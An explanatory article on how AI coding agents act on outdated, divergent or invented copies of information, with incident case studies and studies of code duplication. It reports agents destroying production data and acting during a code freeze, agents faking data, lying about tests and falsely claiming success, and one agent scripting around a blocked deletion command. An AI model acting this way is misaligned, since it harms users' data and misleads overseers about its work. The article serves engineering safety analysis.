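# How AI agents come to act on outdated, divergent or invented copies of information

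## What is a shadow copy, and how does it differ from its source?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as file editors, databases and search. Agents work from copies of information: the contents of a file they read earlier, a note from last week's session, a figure they carried from one document into another. A shadow copy is a second version of this kind that an agent relies on although nothing keeps it in line with the original. (The Windows backup feature of the same name is something else.)

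Say an online shop keeps its prices in a settings file, where a mug costs $12. An agent reads the file and copies the price into a promotional email. The next day the owner raises the price in the settings file to $14. The email still lists $12, and an agent that later relies on it to answer a customer will quote the wrong price.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) set up a similar case in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*. Their agent maintained the code of a small shop, whose settings file set the minimum order for free shipping at 100. After the agent had read the file, an edit it did not see lowered the minimum to 50. When the researchers asked whether an order of 60 qualified for free shipping, the agent answered no. The outdated copy was in the agent's own record of its work rather than in a second file.

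### Why an agent works only from copies

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file itself, so it writes a request (a tool call), and the harness, the software around the model, carries it out. The harness then adds the result to the text the model receives at the next step. Anthropic uses "harness" this way in its glossary for Claude Code, its coding agent, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Usage varies a little. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the agent to include everything around the model that lets it act.

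The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it holds the conversation so far, file contents, command outputs, standing instructions and saved notes. The state of the world the agent works in, meaning the facts that hold there at a given moment, is outside the window. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing that state, includes the local machine's files and running processes in it, along with the data held by remote services. Rapoport (2026) points out in *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed* that, for the model, a file the harness has never read into the window might as well not exist.

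An agent works from readings, each taken at a particular time. If c(t) is the content of a file at time t, an agent that reads the file at time t₁ gets c(t₁). In the usual design, the harness appends that text to the record and never updates it, even when the agent itself edits the file a minute later. In one example from *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an agent read a Python file, changed it, and then attempted another edit based on the first reading. The edit failed because the text it was meant to replace was no longer there. Agents reread files quite often. With Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, 834 of 3,207 file reads (26%) were of files the agent had already read. But the harness adds each new reading without removing the old ones, so the context window can end up holding several versions of one file.

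Liu and colleagues give an exact definition of staleness for this setting. Let o be what an agent got by reading some resource R. At a later step j, o is stale if it is still in the context and

o ≠ read_j(R),

where read_j(R) is what a fresh reading at step j would return. Age does not come into it. A year-old reading of a file that nobody has touched is not stale, and a reading three seconds old can be. The trouble is that the agent has only the left-hand side of the comparison. To learn whether the two sides differ it must read again, or the harness must alert it. Claude Code adds a note to the conversation when a file that Claude read earlier changes on disk, but Liu and colleagues found little support of this kind in agent software generally.

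Some copies outlast the context window. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and a price the agent read in a file may then survive only as a line in that summary. Memory notes, which an agent stores in one session to use in a later one, last longer still. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of such notes, whichever comes first, at the start of every session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, treats this persistence as a difference in kind. An agent that forgets everything after each task can do harm only with what it read during that task, whereas an agent with stored records acts on older material and seldom checks where it came from or whether it is still current.

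Having two versions of something is not in itself a fault. After Claude Code summarises a conversation, it rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, so its copy stays linked to the source. A program can also avoid keeping a copy. When Rapoport, who works at the security company Backslash, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write a deployment script containing a secret key, in 8 of 12 runs the model wrote a script that reads the key from its file each time it runs. In the other four it asked first and wrote no script. The scripts it wrote store the key's location instead of the key, so they pick up any change to the key the next time they run.

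### The authoritative source and the rule against repetition

The authoritative source is the one record that people have agreed to go by when copies disagree. Database engineers call it the system of record or the source of truth, and *Derived Data*, the third part of Martin Kleppmann's textbook *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, contrasts it with data derived from it. A record's authority comes from this agreement more than from its accuracy. If the shop's owner types 41 instead of 14, the settings file doesn't match what the owner wanted, but it is still the file to correct. An agent that finds 12 in one place and 14 in another has to know which record people agreed on, because it can't tell from the numbers alone.

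Programmers have a rule about this, "don't repeat yourself", or DRY. Andy Hunt and Dave Thomas introduced it in their 1999 book *The Pragmatic Programmer*, under the heading "The Evils of Duplication". Hunt and Thomas (2004) restated it in a magazine column, *OO in One Sentence*, saying that a system should contain a "single, unambiguous, and authoritative representation" of each thing its programmers know about it. They allow copies where they are unavoidable, as when a database product forces a programmer to keep the same definition in two places, provided that only one is authoritative and, ideally, that a program generates the other from it.

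Many programmers have taken the rule to mean only that they should not copy and paste code. In *Orthogonality and the DRY Principle*, an interview with Venners (2003), Thomas said that it also covers database layouts, test plans and documentation, and that two ways of expressing the same thing will most likely "fall out of step with each other". He complained of the same misreading around the book's twentieth anniversary, in a remark that appears in Changelog's *Why do so many developers get DRY wrong?*. Identical text can also express different knowledge. For example, the number 50 can be the free-shipping threshold in one file and the maximum number of items in an order in another, and joining the two would be a mistake. A help page that promises free shipping "from fifty dollars" does repeat the threshold in the settings file, but a search for duplicate text will not find it because the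 wording is different.

Generating the copies takes work too. Venners described a tool he wrote that read a database's layout and generated the matching layer of C code, so he could rerun it after every change to the database. That tool was worth the effort. On another project, his manager talked him out of building a similar one because somebody would have had to maintain it, and Venners came to agree. Hunt replied that the investment makes sense where people expect frequent change. A good deal of repetition is harmless because the source never changes or nobody uses the copy, and the rule helps people decide which repetition to worry about.

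### Stale copies, divergent copies and references to nothing

A copy is stale when it differs from its source because the source has changed since the copy was made. The $12 in the email was right on the day the agent wrote it, and it became wrong when the owner changed the source. Once somebody notices, a stale copy is easy to fix by rereading the source and overwriting the old value.

A divergent copy is one that has changed since it was made. Suppose a colleague edits the price in the email to $11 for a weekend sale and leaves the settings file at $12. The source hasn't changed, but overwriting the email with $12 would undo the colleague's edit, so someone has to work out which differences were intended. Code diverges in the same way when several versions of one function each receive different fixes. Bill Harding, who runs the code-analysis company GitClear, describes the result in LeadDev's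 *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) as "five different implementations of the same thing that are similar yet different". Drift is the growth of such differences over time, whether the source or the copy is changing.

A fabricated reference has no source, so it is a copy only in form. It points to a paper, court case, file or software package that does not exist, such as a citation that a model composes from memory with a plausible title and authors. A price can pass a check on Monday and be wrong on Tuesday, but a fabricated reference is wrong from the start, so checking it once, when the agent writes it down, is enough to expose it.

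In all of these failures, the agent acts without consulting the source, usually when it could have done so. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) measured this in coding agents after researchers put one outdated line into their files of standing instructions. An outdated line does harm only when a task leads the agent to depend on it. When the line gave an old command for running the tests, agents working in Claude Code used that command in 78 of 80 runs. When it gave an old location for a file, the agents went there in none of 84 runs, because they found the right file by themselves within two calls.

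Rapoport's test of Claude Code, with Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, comes closest to the case of the mug. An agent read a settings file in which the login requirement was switched off. The tester then switched it on without telling the agent, and asked for a second settings file for the live system, based on the first. Each model wrote the new file with the login requirement off in 10 of 12 runs. (In another scenario of the same test, a stale reading led to a production database being emptied.) Claude Code has a guard that stops an agent from overwriting a file that has changed since the agent read it. But it checks only the file the agent is about to write, so it could not catch an outdated value copied from one file into another.

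This differs from an ordinary reasoning error, in which a model has the right facts and draws the wrong conclusion. The agent in the shipping example correctly reasoned that 60 is less than 100. Liu and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by experiment. They took 40 questions that an agent could answer from a set of text files, altered a fact in the files, let the agent read the altered sentence, and then restored the original without telling the agent. On untouched files, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each answered all 40 questions correctly. When the files were altered and then restored, they answered 20, 15 and 24 correctly. The questions were no harder the second time, so the drop came from the agents relying on the altered text they had read earlier.

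The distinction is less clear than those numbers make it seem, because deciding when to look again is a matter of judgement, and models differ in it. In another of Rapoport's scenarios, a database had moved to a new address. Sonnet 5 wrote the old address into the code in 11 of 12 runs, and Opus 5 in only one. Yet Opus 5 did no better than Sonnet 5 on the login setting, so a model that checks in one case does not reliably check in another.

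### How quickly copies go wrong

Suppose a source changes on average once every 10 days and an agent holds a copy that is 5 days old. How likely is the copy to be out of date? Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, answered this for the copies of web pages that a search engine keeps. They assumed that changes come at random moments, independently of one another, at a fixed average rate λ (a Poisson process). The waiting time T until the next change then has the probability density λe^(−λt), and integrating this from 0 to t gives

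P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

With λ = 0.1 per day and t = 5 days, this chance is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. It passes one half at about 7 days. It depends only on the product λt, so it is also 39% for a file that colleagues change every 10 minutes on average and that an agent read 5 minutes ago. Another of Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas shows that an agent has a correct copy about 79% of the time if it refreshes every 5 days, and about 95% if it refreshes daily.

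Real changes don't fit the formula exactly. *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data* (2020) uses the same formula and acknowledges that some updates are correlated, but still finds it a reasonable estimate. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites evidence that people modify most web pages during American working hours. If settings files follow a similar pattern, a copy an agent made on Friday evening is more likely to still be correct on Sunday than the formula implies, and a copy made on Monday morning is less likely to be correct by that afternoon. The formula also counts changes that someone later reverses, even though the copy is correct again after the reversal.

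The chance that at least one copy is out of date grows with the number of copies. Suppose a price is stored in five places, and whoever changes it has a 95% chance of updating each one. If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that all five are correct afterwards is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten copies, it is about 60%. With a single representation, as Hunt and Thomas recommend, it is 95%.

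Independence is a strong assumption here. If one search-and-replace command updates every copy or none, the figure returns to 95%. If each miss falls in a different update, it drops to 75%, the lowest possible value. For copies in the same format and folder, the figure is probably close to 95%. It is lower for a price that appears as a number in two files, as a word in a help page and as a remark in an agent's memory notes, because no single search will find them all.

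## How have wrong copies led agents to destroy real data?

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free online courses in data and machine-learning engineering. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev, the community's founder, was supervising the agent. He gave an hour-by-hour account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* and discussed the deletion again in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Understanding the deletion requires some knowledge of Terraform, the tool the agent was using.

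### Terraform and its state file

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, creates and removes servers, databases and networks at cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The user lists the objects they want in a configuration, and Terraform creates them. It also keeps a state file that records which real object belongs to each configuration entry. According to HashiCorp's *State*, Terraform writes an object's identity into this file when it creates the object, and uses the file to work out every later change.

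According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, `terraform apply` creates objects that are in the configuration but not in the state file, and removes objects that are in the state file but not in the configuration. `terraform destroy` removes every object in the state file.

Before each operation, Terraform normally compares the objects in S with the provider's current information, so it picks up changes to those objects. It does not search the cloud account for objects that are missing from S. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and identified objects by labels at the provider, but some objects and some providers don't support labels. The state file is therefore the authoritative source on which objects Terraform manages, but only a copy of the information about what exists in the account.

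By default, Terraform keeps the state file in the folder where the user runs Terraform. Grigorev had recently changed computers. He believed his state file was in online storage, but it was on the old computer.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Grigorev wanted to move the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He already managed the course platform with Terraform, and he decided to add the new site to the same set-up so that the two could share a private network, which he estimates would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the projects separate, but he overruled it.

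At about 10 p.m. the agent ran Terraform on the new computer. With no state file there, S was empty, so Terraform planned to create everything in the configuration, including a second copy of the already running course platform. Grigorev told Rootly that he expected five or six new objects and saw about a hundred. He had switched off the agent's permission prompts, so Terraform was already creating them. He stopped the agent and asked why there were so many. It answered that Terraform had no record of any existing objects.

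Some duplicates now existed alongside the originals. Grigorev asked the agent to identify the new objects with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. He recalls telling it not to touch production (the live system) and to show him the list first. For this part, the agent read the AWS account directly, and neither of Grigorev's descriptions of the incident mentions any damage from this step.

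Meanwhile Grigorev packed the Terraform folder on the old computer into an archive, copied it to the new one and pointed the agent to it, so that the agent could compare the new objects with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. Grigorev didn't notice that this replaced the state file listing the duplicates with the old one, which listed the production system.

The agent then had trouble deleting some of the duplicates individually and announced that it would run `terraform destroy` instead. It reasoned that because Terraform had created these objects, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". The plan would have been sensible if the state file had listed only duplicates, but by then it listed production, so the command removed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the course platform. Any remaining duplicates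 would have survived, because the file did not list them.

When the deletion ran, the state file described production more accurately than it had all evening. The agent's idea of what the file contained was out of date because the agent had unpacked the archive. The outdated edit in *CORVUS* failed harmlessly because an edit has to name the text it replaces, but `terraform destroy` can run without naming what it removes. Terraform would normally have asked for confirmation, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval.

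This explanation of the agent's reasoning depends on Grigorev's two accounts of what the agent wrote, which differ. In his post, the agent says it cannot delete the objects, but in the interview it calls deleting them one by one "boring".

AWS had made its nightly backup at 2 a.m., but when Grigorev went to restore it, the backups had disappeared along with the database. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, deleting a database also deletes its automated backups by default, but not manual snapshots. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he could not see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. He was fortunate, since recovery only "might be possible" for up to six days, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*.

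"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote. He had let the agent run Terraform's commands without reviewing them, and he had never fully tested his backups. Nolan (2026) points out in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that users can require Claude Code to ask before certain actions, so the permission prompts were his decision too. Still, the agent overwrote a live record with an archive that Grigorev had supplied for comparison, and then chose a command that applied to the whole set-up. Grigorev told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `terraform destroy`. He still does not blame the agent, because his way of working had given it access to production.

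### Gemini CLI and the folder that did not exist

Seven months earlier, in July 2025, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, lost a user's files after treating a failed command as a success. The user, Anuraag Gupta, was a product manager trying out the tool. He published an analysis of the session, but Vanlightly wrote in *Remediation* that the post had already been deleted. The fullest account that remains is WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), which draws on Gupta's analysis. It is the only report listed in the AI Incident Database's entry, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. The entry dates the incident to 21 July and links to Gupta's bug report and a purported transcript.

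Gupta asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the contents into a new one. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed.

According to Gupta's analysis, if a command tries to move a file to a destination that does not exist, Windows renames the file instead. Suppose an agent tries to move a.txt, b.txt and c.txt into a folder called "new" that does not exist. The first command turns a.txt into a file called "new". The second gives b.txt the same name, which overwrites the contents of a.txt, and the third overwrites those of b.txt, leaving only the contents of c.txt. The agent overwrote Gupta's files in this way, and it treated each command as a successful move.

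Vanlightly reports that the agent checked its work by listing the source folder, found no files there and declared this stage complete. But a successful move also leaves the source folder empty, so this check could not reveal that anything had gone wrong. Listing the destination folder would have revealed the problem.

When Gupta asked it to undo the change, the agent tried to retrieve the files from the folder that had never existed. It eventually apologized, in a message reproduced in a reader discussion on frontpage. By then it had concluded that the command to create the folder had probably failed, but it still wrote that it had sent the files "to an unknown location". If Gupta's analysis is right, this was also wrong, because the moves had overwritten all but one of the files. Vanlightly doubts that an agent in this position should attempt a repair, since it would plan the repair from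 the same mistaken beliefs.

Users of other coding tools have described related failures. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a post on the Cursor forum, an agent was renaming hundreds of photos on a Mac. Its script relied on a feature of the command shell bash, but the Mac was running a different shell, zsh, so every photo received the same new name and about 883 files became one. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's Antigravity reported that its agent had claimed to have finished a piece of work, with passing tests, when none of the new files existed on disk.

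### Replit's invented data and the rollback that worked

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, also lost a production database in July 2025. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted it during a code freeze, when he had told the agent to change nothing. According to WinBuzzer, Replit's chief executive called the event "unacceptable", and the agent had also created fake data and lied about its tests.

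The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback (returning the database to an earlier version) was impossible and that the data was gone for good. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Grigorev had made the opposite mistake, counting on backups that no longer existed. In both cases, only an attempt to restore the data showed whether it could be recovered.

### Why these cases give no rate

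Reports like these cannot show how often agents destroy data, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong. People are also more likely to write up a spectacular loss than a small one, and companies have reasons not to disclose their losses.

People may not even agree on which incidents to count. Nolan describes a dispute over a series of outages at Amazon. Internal documents first cited changes made with generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Rates have to come from controlled experiments, such as changing a source without notice and counting how often an agent acts on the wrong target.

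### Which safeguards would have stopped the deletions

HashiCorp recommends keeping the state file in remote storage instead of on one person's computer. If Grigorev had done so, the new computer would have started with the production record. Terraform would have planned the five or six additions he expected, leaving no duplicates to clean up. The archive would also have had no live state file to overwrite, because Terraform normally keeps no state on the local disk when it uses remote storage, as HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking* explains. HashiCorp says that, since version 1.1.7, Terraform has ignored a stray local state file when used with the company's own remote service.

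Grigorev has since moved his state file to S3, AWS's file storage. This does not make `terraform destroy` any safer, because if both projects shared one set-up, the state file would still list production and the command would still remove it. He has now also separated the two set-ups, as the agent had recommended at the start. Had they been separate then, the command would have removed only the new website.

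Remote storage often comes with locking. According to HashiCorp's *State Locking*, a lock prevents anyone else from writing to the state file while one operation is changing it. On S3, users must turn it on themselves. Locking would probably have made no difference at DataTalks.Club, since neither account describes two operations competing for the file.

Terraform has another check that addresses this failure more directly. Every state file has a "lineage", an identifier assigned when the file is created, and a serial number that rises with each change. HashiCorp's *terraform state push command* describes an upload command that refuses a file if its lineage differs from that of the file it would replace, or if its serial number is lower. The production file and the new computer's file had separate origins, so their lineages should have differed. The serial number check alone might have let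 the production file through, because that file had been in use for a long time and probably had the higher number. But neither check ran, because the agent unpacked an archive over a local file instead of using the upload command.

Deletion protection can block the deletion itself, whichever state file Terraform is using. If the configuration marks a database with the setting `prevent_destroy`, the `terraform destroy` command stops with an error. The setting has no effect once someone deletes the database's entry from the configuration, and HashiCorp advises using it sparingly because it also blocks some legitimate changes. AWS has a separate setting that blocks deletion of a database until someone turns it off. Grigorev enabled both after the incident.

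An agent with enough access can undo either protection. The Terraform error message reproduced in HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* lists disabling `prevent_destroy` as one way to continue. Grigorev told Rootly he had seen a post about an agent that was blocked from using a deletion command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing. He concludes that an agent should have no way to reach production. HashiCorp describes one way to arrange this, with separate AWS accounts for testing and production, but Grigorev judged that excessive for a project he runs alone and kept a single account.

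Gemini CLI did not check the disk after changing it. If it had checked that the new folder existed before moving the first file, it would not have destroyed Gupta's files. In his own analysis, Gupta lists the lack of this "read-after-write" check as a fault. Checking only after the last move would have revealed the loss too late to prevent it. In the photo case, a count after the first two renames would have found one renamed file instead of two, when only one photo had been lost rather than 882.

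At DataTalks.Club, the equivalent check would have been to inspect the state file with `terraform show` after unpacking the archive. The output would have included the production database. Grigorev now has Terraform generate a plan, reads it and runs the commands himself. Doing so then would have stopped the mistake at two points, first at the hundred unexpected objects and again before the deletion.

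Backups outside the tool's control reduce the damage from these mistakes, though they don't prevent them. Grigorev now exports copies of the database to S3, where deleting the database does not affect them. Every night a program also builds a database from the latest automated backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to confirm that it works. For ordinary files, a user in the frontpage discussion recommends saving a version with git, a version-control program, before every request to an agent. Another points out that an agent can delete git's history along with everything else in the project folder, so a second copy has to be somewhere the agent cannot write. Even with a good nightly backup, a database deleted at 11 p.m. and restored from a 2 a.m. copy loses the 21 hours of work in between.

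## Why do coding agents duplicate code and configuration?

Programmers often complain that coding agents create duplicates. They ask for a change to one file and find a new file beside it, a parallel set of folders, or several versions of a module under slightly different names. Bill Harding of GitClear told LeadDev that whenever a programmer wants something, "AI creates a new package for it". We can't tell from these complaints how often this happens, because people rarely post about an agent that edited the right file. Each duplicate is a potential shadow copy, since two functions that do the same job behave the same way only until somebody changes one of them.

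### The RepoReuse test

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, measured how often agents rewrite code that a project already contains. Their test, RepoReuse, has 75 chains of programming tasks in five established Python libraries, including the charting library seaborn. Each chain has five turns, and the agent must write three new functions in each turn. Every turn starts a fresh session with no record of the earlier ones, but the files the agent wrote remain in the project. From the second turn on, the request lists the names, locations and behaviour of the functions the agent has already written and encourages the agent to reuse them. The request never names the library's own functions that would help, so the agent has to find those itself.

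Each turn has a reference solution, and the functions it calls are that turn's targets, the ones an agent should have reused. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, traced which functions in a library call which others, picked a group of related functions, and wrote a task along with a solution that calls them. A program then ran each solution and recorded its outputs as the expected test results. From the second turn on, reference solutions call an average of 1.9 of the library's own functions and 2.4 functions from earlier turns.

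Reuse is the share of targets that the agent's new code calls:

reuse = targets called / all targets.

Recall is the share of targets that the agent read during the current turn, and reading a single line of a function is enough to count. An agent re-implements a target if its new code calls at least 80% of the functions that the target calls, but not the target itself. The measure ignores functions built into Python and skips targets that call fewer than three other functions. Once a chain contains a re-implementation, it counts as duplicated for all its remaining turns.

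The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each in two harnesses. The harness mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The eight combinations worked through 3,000 turns in all, with these average results:

| | First turn measured | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets read (recall) | 83.6% | 35.4% |
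| Library targets reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own earlier functions reused | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains containing duplicated logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The share of duplicated chains can only rise, because a chain with a duplicate at turn 2 still counts as duplicated at turn 5. If every turn carried an independent 13.8% chance of a new duplicate, about 52% of chains would contain one by turn 5 (1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵). The rise to 50.8% therefore shows that duplicates accumulated, but not that agents became more likely to create them. The fall in reuse of the agents' own functions, which occurred in all eight combinations, is better evidence of a decline.

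The tests detected none of this. Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely moved as the chains went on, although the rates they print are averages over all five turns, ranging from 71% to 92% depending on the combination. Duplication also varied widely between models. By the last turn, 25% to 33% of DeepSeek-v4.1-flash's chains contained duplicated logic, compared with 57% to 69% of Qwen3.7-plus's.

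### Why agents rewrite code they have read

Agents can fail to reuse a function because they never found it, or because they found it and wrote their own version anyway. RepoReuse separates these causes by comparing what agents read with what they called.

Agents failed to reuse library code partly because they hadn't found it. They were more likely to reuse functions they had read, and the combinations that read more of the library generally reused more of it. But as the chains went on, agents read far less of the library and reused it almost as much as before. Ma and colleagues think the agents were repeating calls they had seen in their own earlier code. If so, an agent at turn 5 was relying on its turn 2 code, rather than the library itself, for how the library works. This did no harm in the test because the library never changed, but in a project where colleagues are editing the library,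 the earlier code can become outdated.

Every combination read at least part of 98.9% or more of the agents' own earlier functions, but reuse ranged from 67% to 86%. Trouble finding these functions therefore cannot explain the failures to reuse them.

In one seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function at turn 4 that subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. At turn 5 it had to summarise values centred in this way, and the request listed the turn 4 function. The agent read the function's source in full and then wrote the calculation again. Its version took 262 lines, compared with 68 for the reference solution, which calls the existing function. The agent's code passed all ten tests, but the project now had two versions of the same calculation.

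The rules of the test probably made this more likely. The instructions required agents to put their work in a new file and leave existing files unchanged. Programmers often adjust a function that is almost right, but these agents could only call it as it was or write another. The turn 4 function also returned its results as plain rows of values, which any new code would have had to take apart again. The targets come from one model's solution, and a sound alternative may call different functions. Some of the missing reuse may therefore reflect reasonable choices. The test also can't assess the complaint that agents create needless new files, since it required a new file at every turn.

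Ma and colleagues then varied the information the agent received about its earlier work, testing only Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. The agent reused 67.8% of its own functions when given the usual list of names and descriptions, 30.0% when given no note about earlier turns, and 29.2% when the request included the complete source code of its earlier files. By the last turn, duplicated logic appeared in 69.3% of the chains with the list, 89.3% with no note, and 94.7% with the source code.

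The researchers conclude that agents lack the disposition to build on existing code, not access to it. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this because, as they acknowledge, the list of functions came with encouragement to reuse them and the source code did not. All three conditions did include general instructions to reuse existing modules "where it makes sense". Providing the full source may also lead to duplication for a simpler reason. A model that has a function's full text in its context window can adapt that text directly, whereas a model that has only the name and a description has to call the function or work out the code afresh.

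With the list, however, the agent opened 13.5 files per turn, about half as many as without any note, and its reuse of library functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%. The agent seems to have treated the list as a reason to stop searching, even though it covered only the agent's own functions.

### Duplication in real projects

Benchmark tasks written by a model may not resemble ordinary work. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compares 617 pull requests, some from agents and some from people, in crewAI, an open-source Python project. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before accepting.

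Text comparison would miss a function that does the same job as another in different words, so they used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that functions with similar behaviour get similar vectors. For each pull request they compared every new function f with every existing function g and kept the highest similarity:

score = max over f and g of cos(v(f), v(g)),

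where v(f) is the vector for f and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They used another program to exclude functions that somebody had merely moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a ratio of nearly 1.9.

The 1.9 ratio compares average resemblance scores, not the number of functions duplicated. The averages are low, so most requests contained nothing close to a copy. A request that adds many functions is also more likely to score high than one that adds few, and the formula doesn't correct for this. Because of these limits, and because the data come from a single project, the result supports the direction of RepoReuse's finding more than its size.

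Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier over review comments on 3,858 pull requests from many Python projects. Comments on agents' work contained less anger and disgust than comments on people's work, and were more often neutral, joyful or sad. The researchers infer that reviewers see plausible code that passes its tests and don't check whether it repeats existing code. This is possible, but they didn't match the comments to the redundancy scores, so the study doesn't show how reviewers reacted to the redundant pull requests. People may also have less reason to get angry at a program.

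The largest figures come from GitClear, which sells code analytics and so has a commercial interest in concern about code quality. With GitKraken, it analysed 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. According to LeadDev, the companies found that duplication, counted as repeats of five or more consecutive meaningful lines, was 81% higher than before AI coding tools. Moves of existing code, which programmers often make to share it, fell by 70%, and calls to other functions in new code fell by 35%. In an earlier analysis, listed in GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, duplicated code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025.

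These trends show that duplication rose while AI use rose, but other things changed in those years too. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) makes this point about GitClear's earlier papers, which, for lack of a better signal, compared code from before and after the release of the coding assistant Copilot. In the 2026 data, about a quarter of commits (saved sets of changes) involved AI. If all commits were the same size and those without AI duplicated as much as before, the AI-assisted commits would have to duplicate more than four times as much to produce an 81% rise. Perhaps they do, but larger commits, unlabelled AI use or changed habits among programmers could account for part of the rise. Comparing AI users with non-users is also difficult, because GitClear found in January 2026 that the heaviest users were already among the most productive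 programmers.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, handled this better by matching projects that had begun accepting agents' pull requests, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025, with similar projects that had not. In the 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, the share of duplicated lines rose by about 8% relative to the matched projects. In 117 projects that already used AI-assisted editors, it fell by about 1%. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. Code complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second.

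Agarwal and colleagues measured duplicated lines as a share of the whole project, which differs from GitClear's measure, so their result does not refute GitClear's. The 401 projects were also adding 77% more lines a month than they otherwise would have, so the number of duplicated lines would grow even if their share stayed constant. A count of repeated lines would probably also miss the seaborn rewrite, which shares the earlier function's logic but little of its text. Overall, the evidence that agents copy text is mixed, while the evidence that they rewrite existing logic is more consistent but comes from one benchmark and one project.

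### How two copies of a function come apart

Suppose the online shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and an agent has written the rule twice:

```
# checkout.py
def free_shipping(total):
    return total > 50

# emails.py
def qualifies_for_free_delivery(order_total):
    return order_total > 50
```

Both functions wrongly exclude orders of exactly $50. After a customer complains at checkout, a programmer changes `>` to `>=` in the first file. A search for `free_shipping` doesn't lead to the second file, and the email tests still pass because none of them covers an order of exactly $50. The function in `emails.py` is now a stale copy, so customers with $50 orders get free shipping but also receive an email telling them to spend a little more to qualify.

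A month later, a colleague changes the email function so that gift cards don't count towards the total. The function is now a divergent copy, so replacing it with the checkout version would fix the old mistake but also remove the gift card rule. An agent comparing the two functions can't tell whether the shop wants gift cards to count at checkout, because the code doesn't record which differences were deliberate.

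Software engineers studied duplicated code, which they call code clones, long before coding agents existed. The standard reference on clones that receive different changes is *Do Code Clones Matter?*, a 2009 paper by Elmar Juergens and colleagues. Huang and colleagues cite it as evidence that inconsistent updates to duplicated code are a primary source of defects. People made the clones in that research, often by copying and pasting. Agents' clones may be harder to keep consistent, because two functions with different names and wording are harder to recognise as duplicates.

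### When a copy is the better choice

Many experienced programmers would rather have some duplication than a badly chosen shared function. Suppose the shop merges its two shipping functions. Wholesale customers need a different threshold at checkout, so somebody adds an option to the shared function. Marketing wants emails to mention an upcoming promotion, so somebody adds another. After a few years the function has eight options, and nobody dares to change it because they might break a forgotten caller. Two short functions would have been easier to maintain. Separating them again is also more work than merging them was, since someone has to find out which options each caller needs.

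This argument is strongest when two pieces of code look alike by coincidence, as with the shipping threshold and the item limit that were both 50. It also applies to scripts that somebody will run once and delete, and early in a project, when programmers have seen only two examples and can't yet tell what a third will share with them. Two teams may also prefer separate copies so that neither has to wait for the other.

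It doesn't apply to the threshold, because checkout and emails have to use the same number whatever else they do differently. The shop can keep two functions and have both read the number from the settings file.

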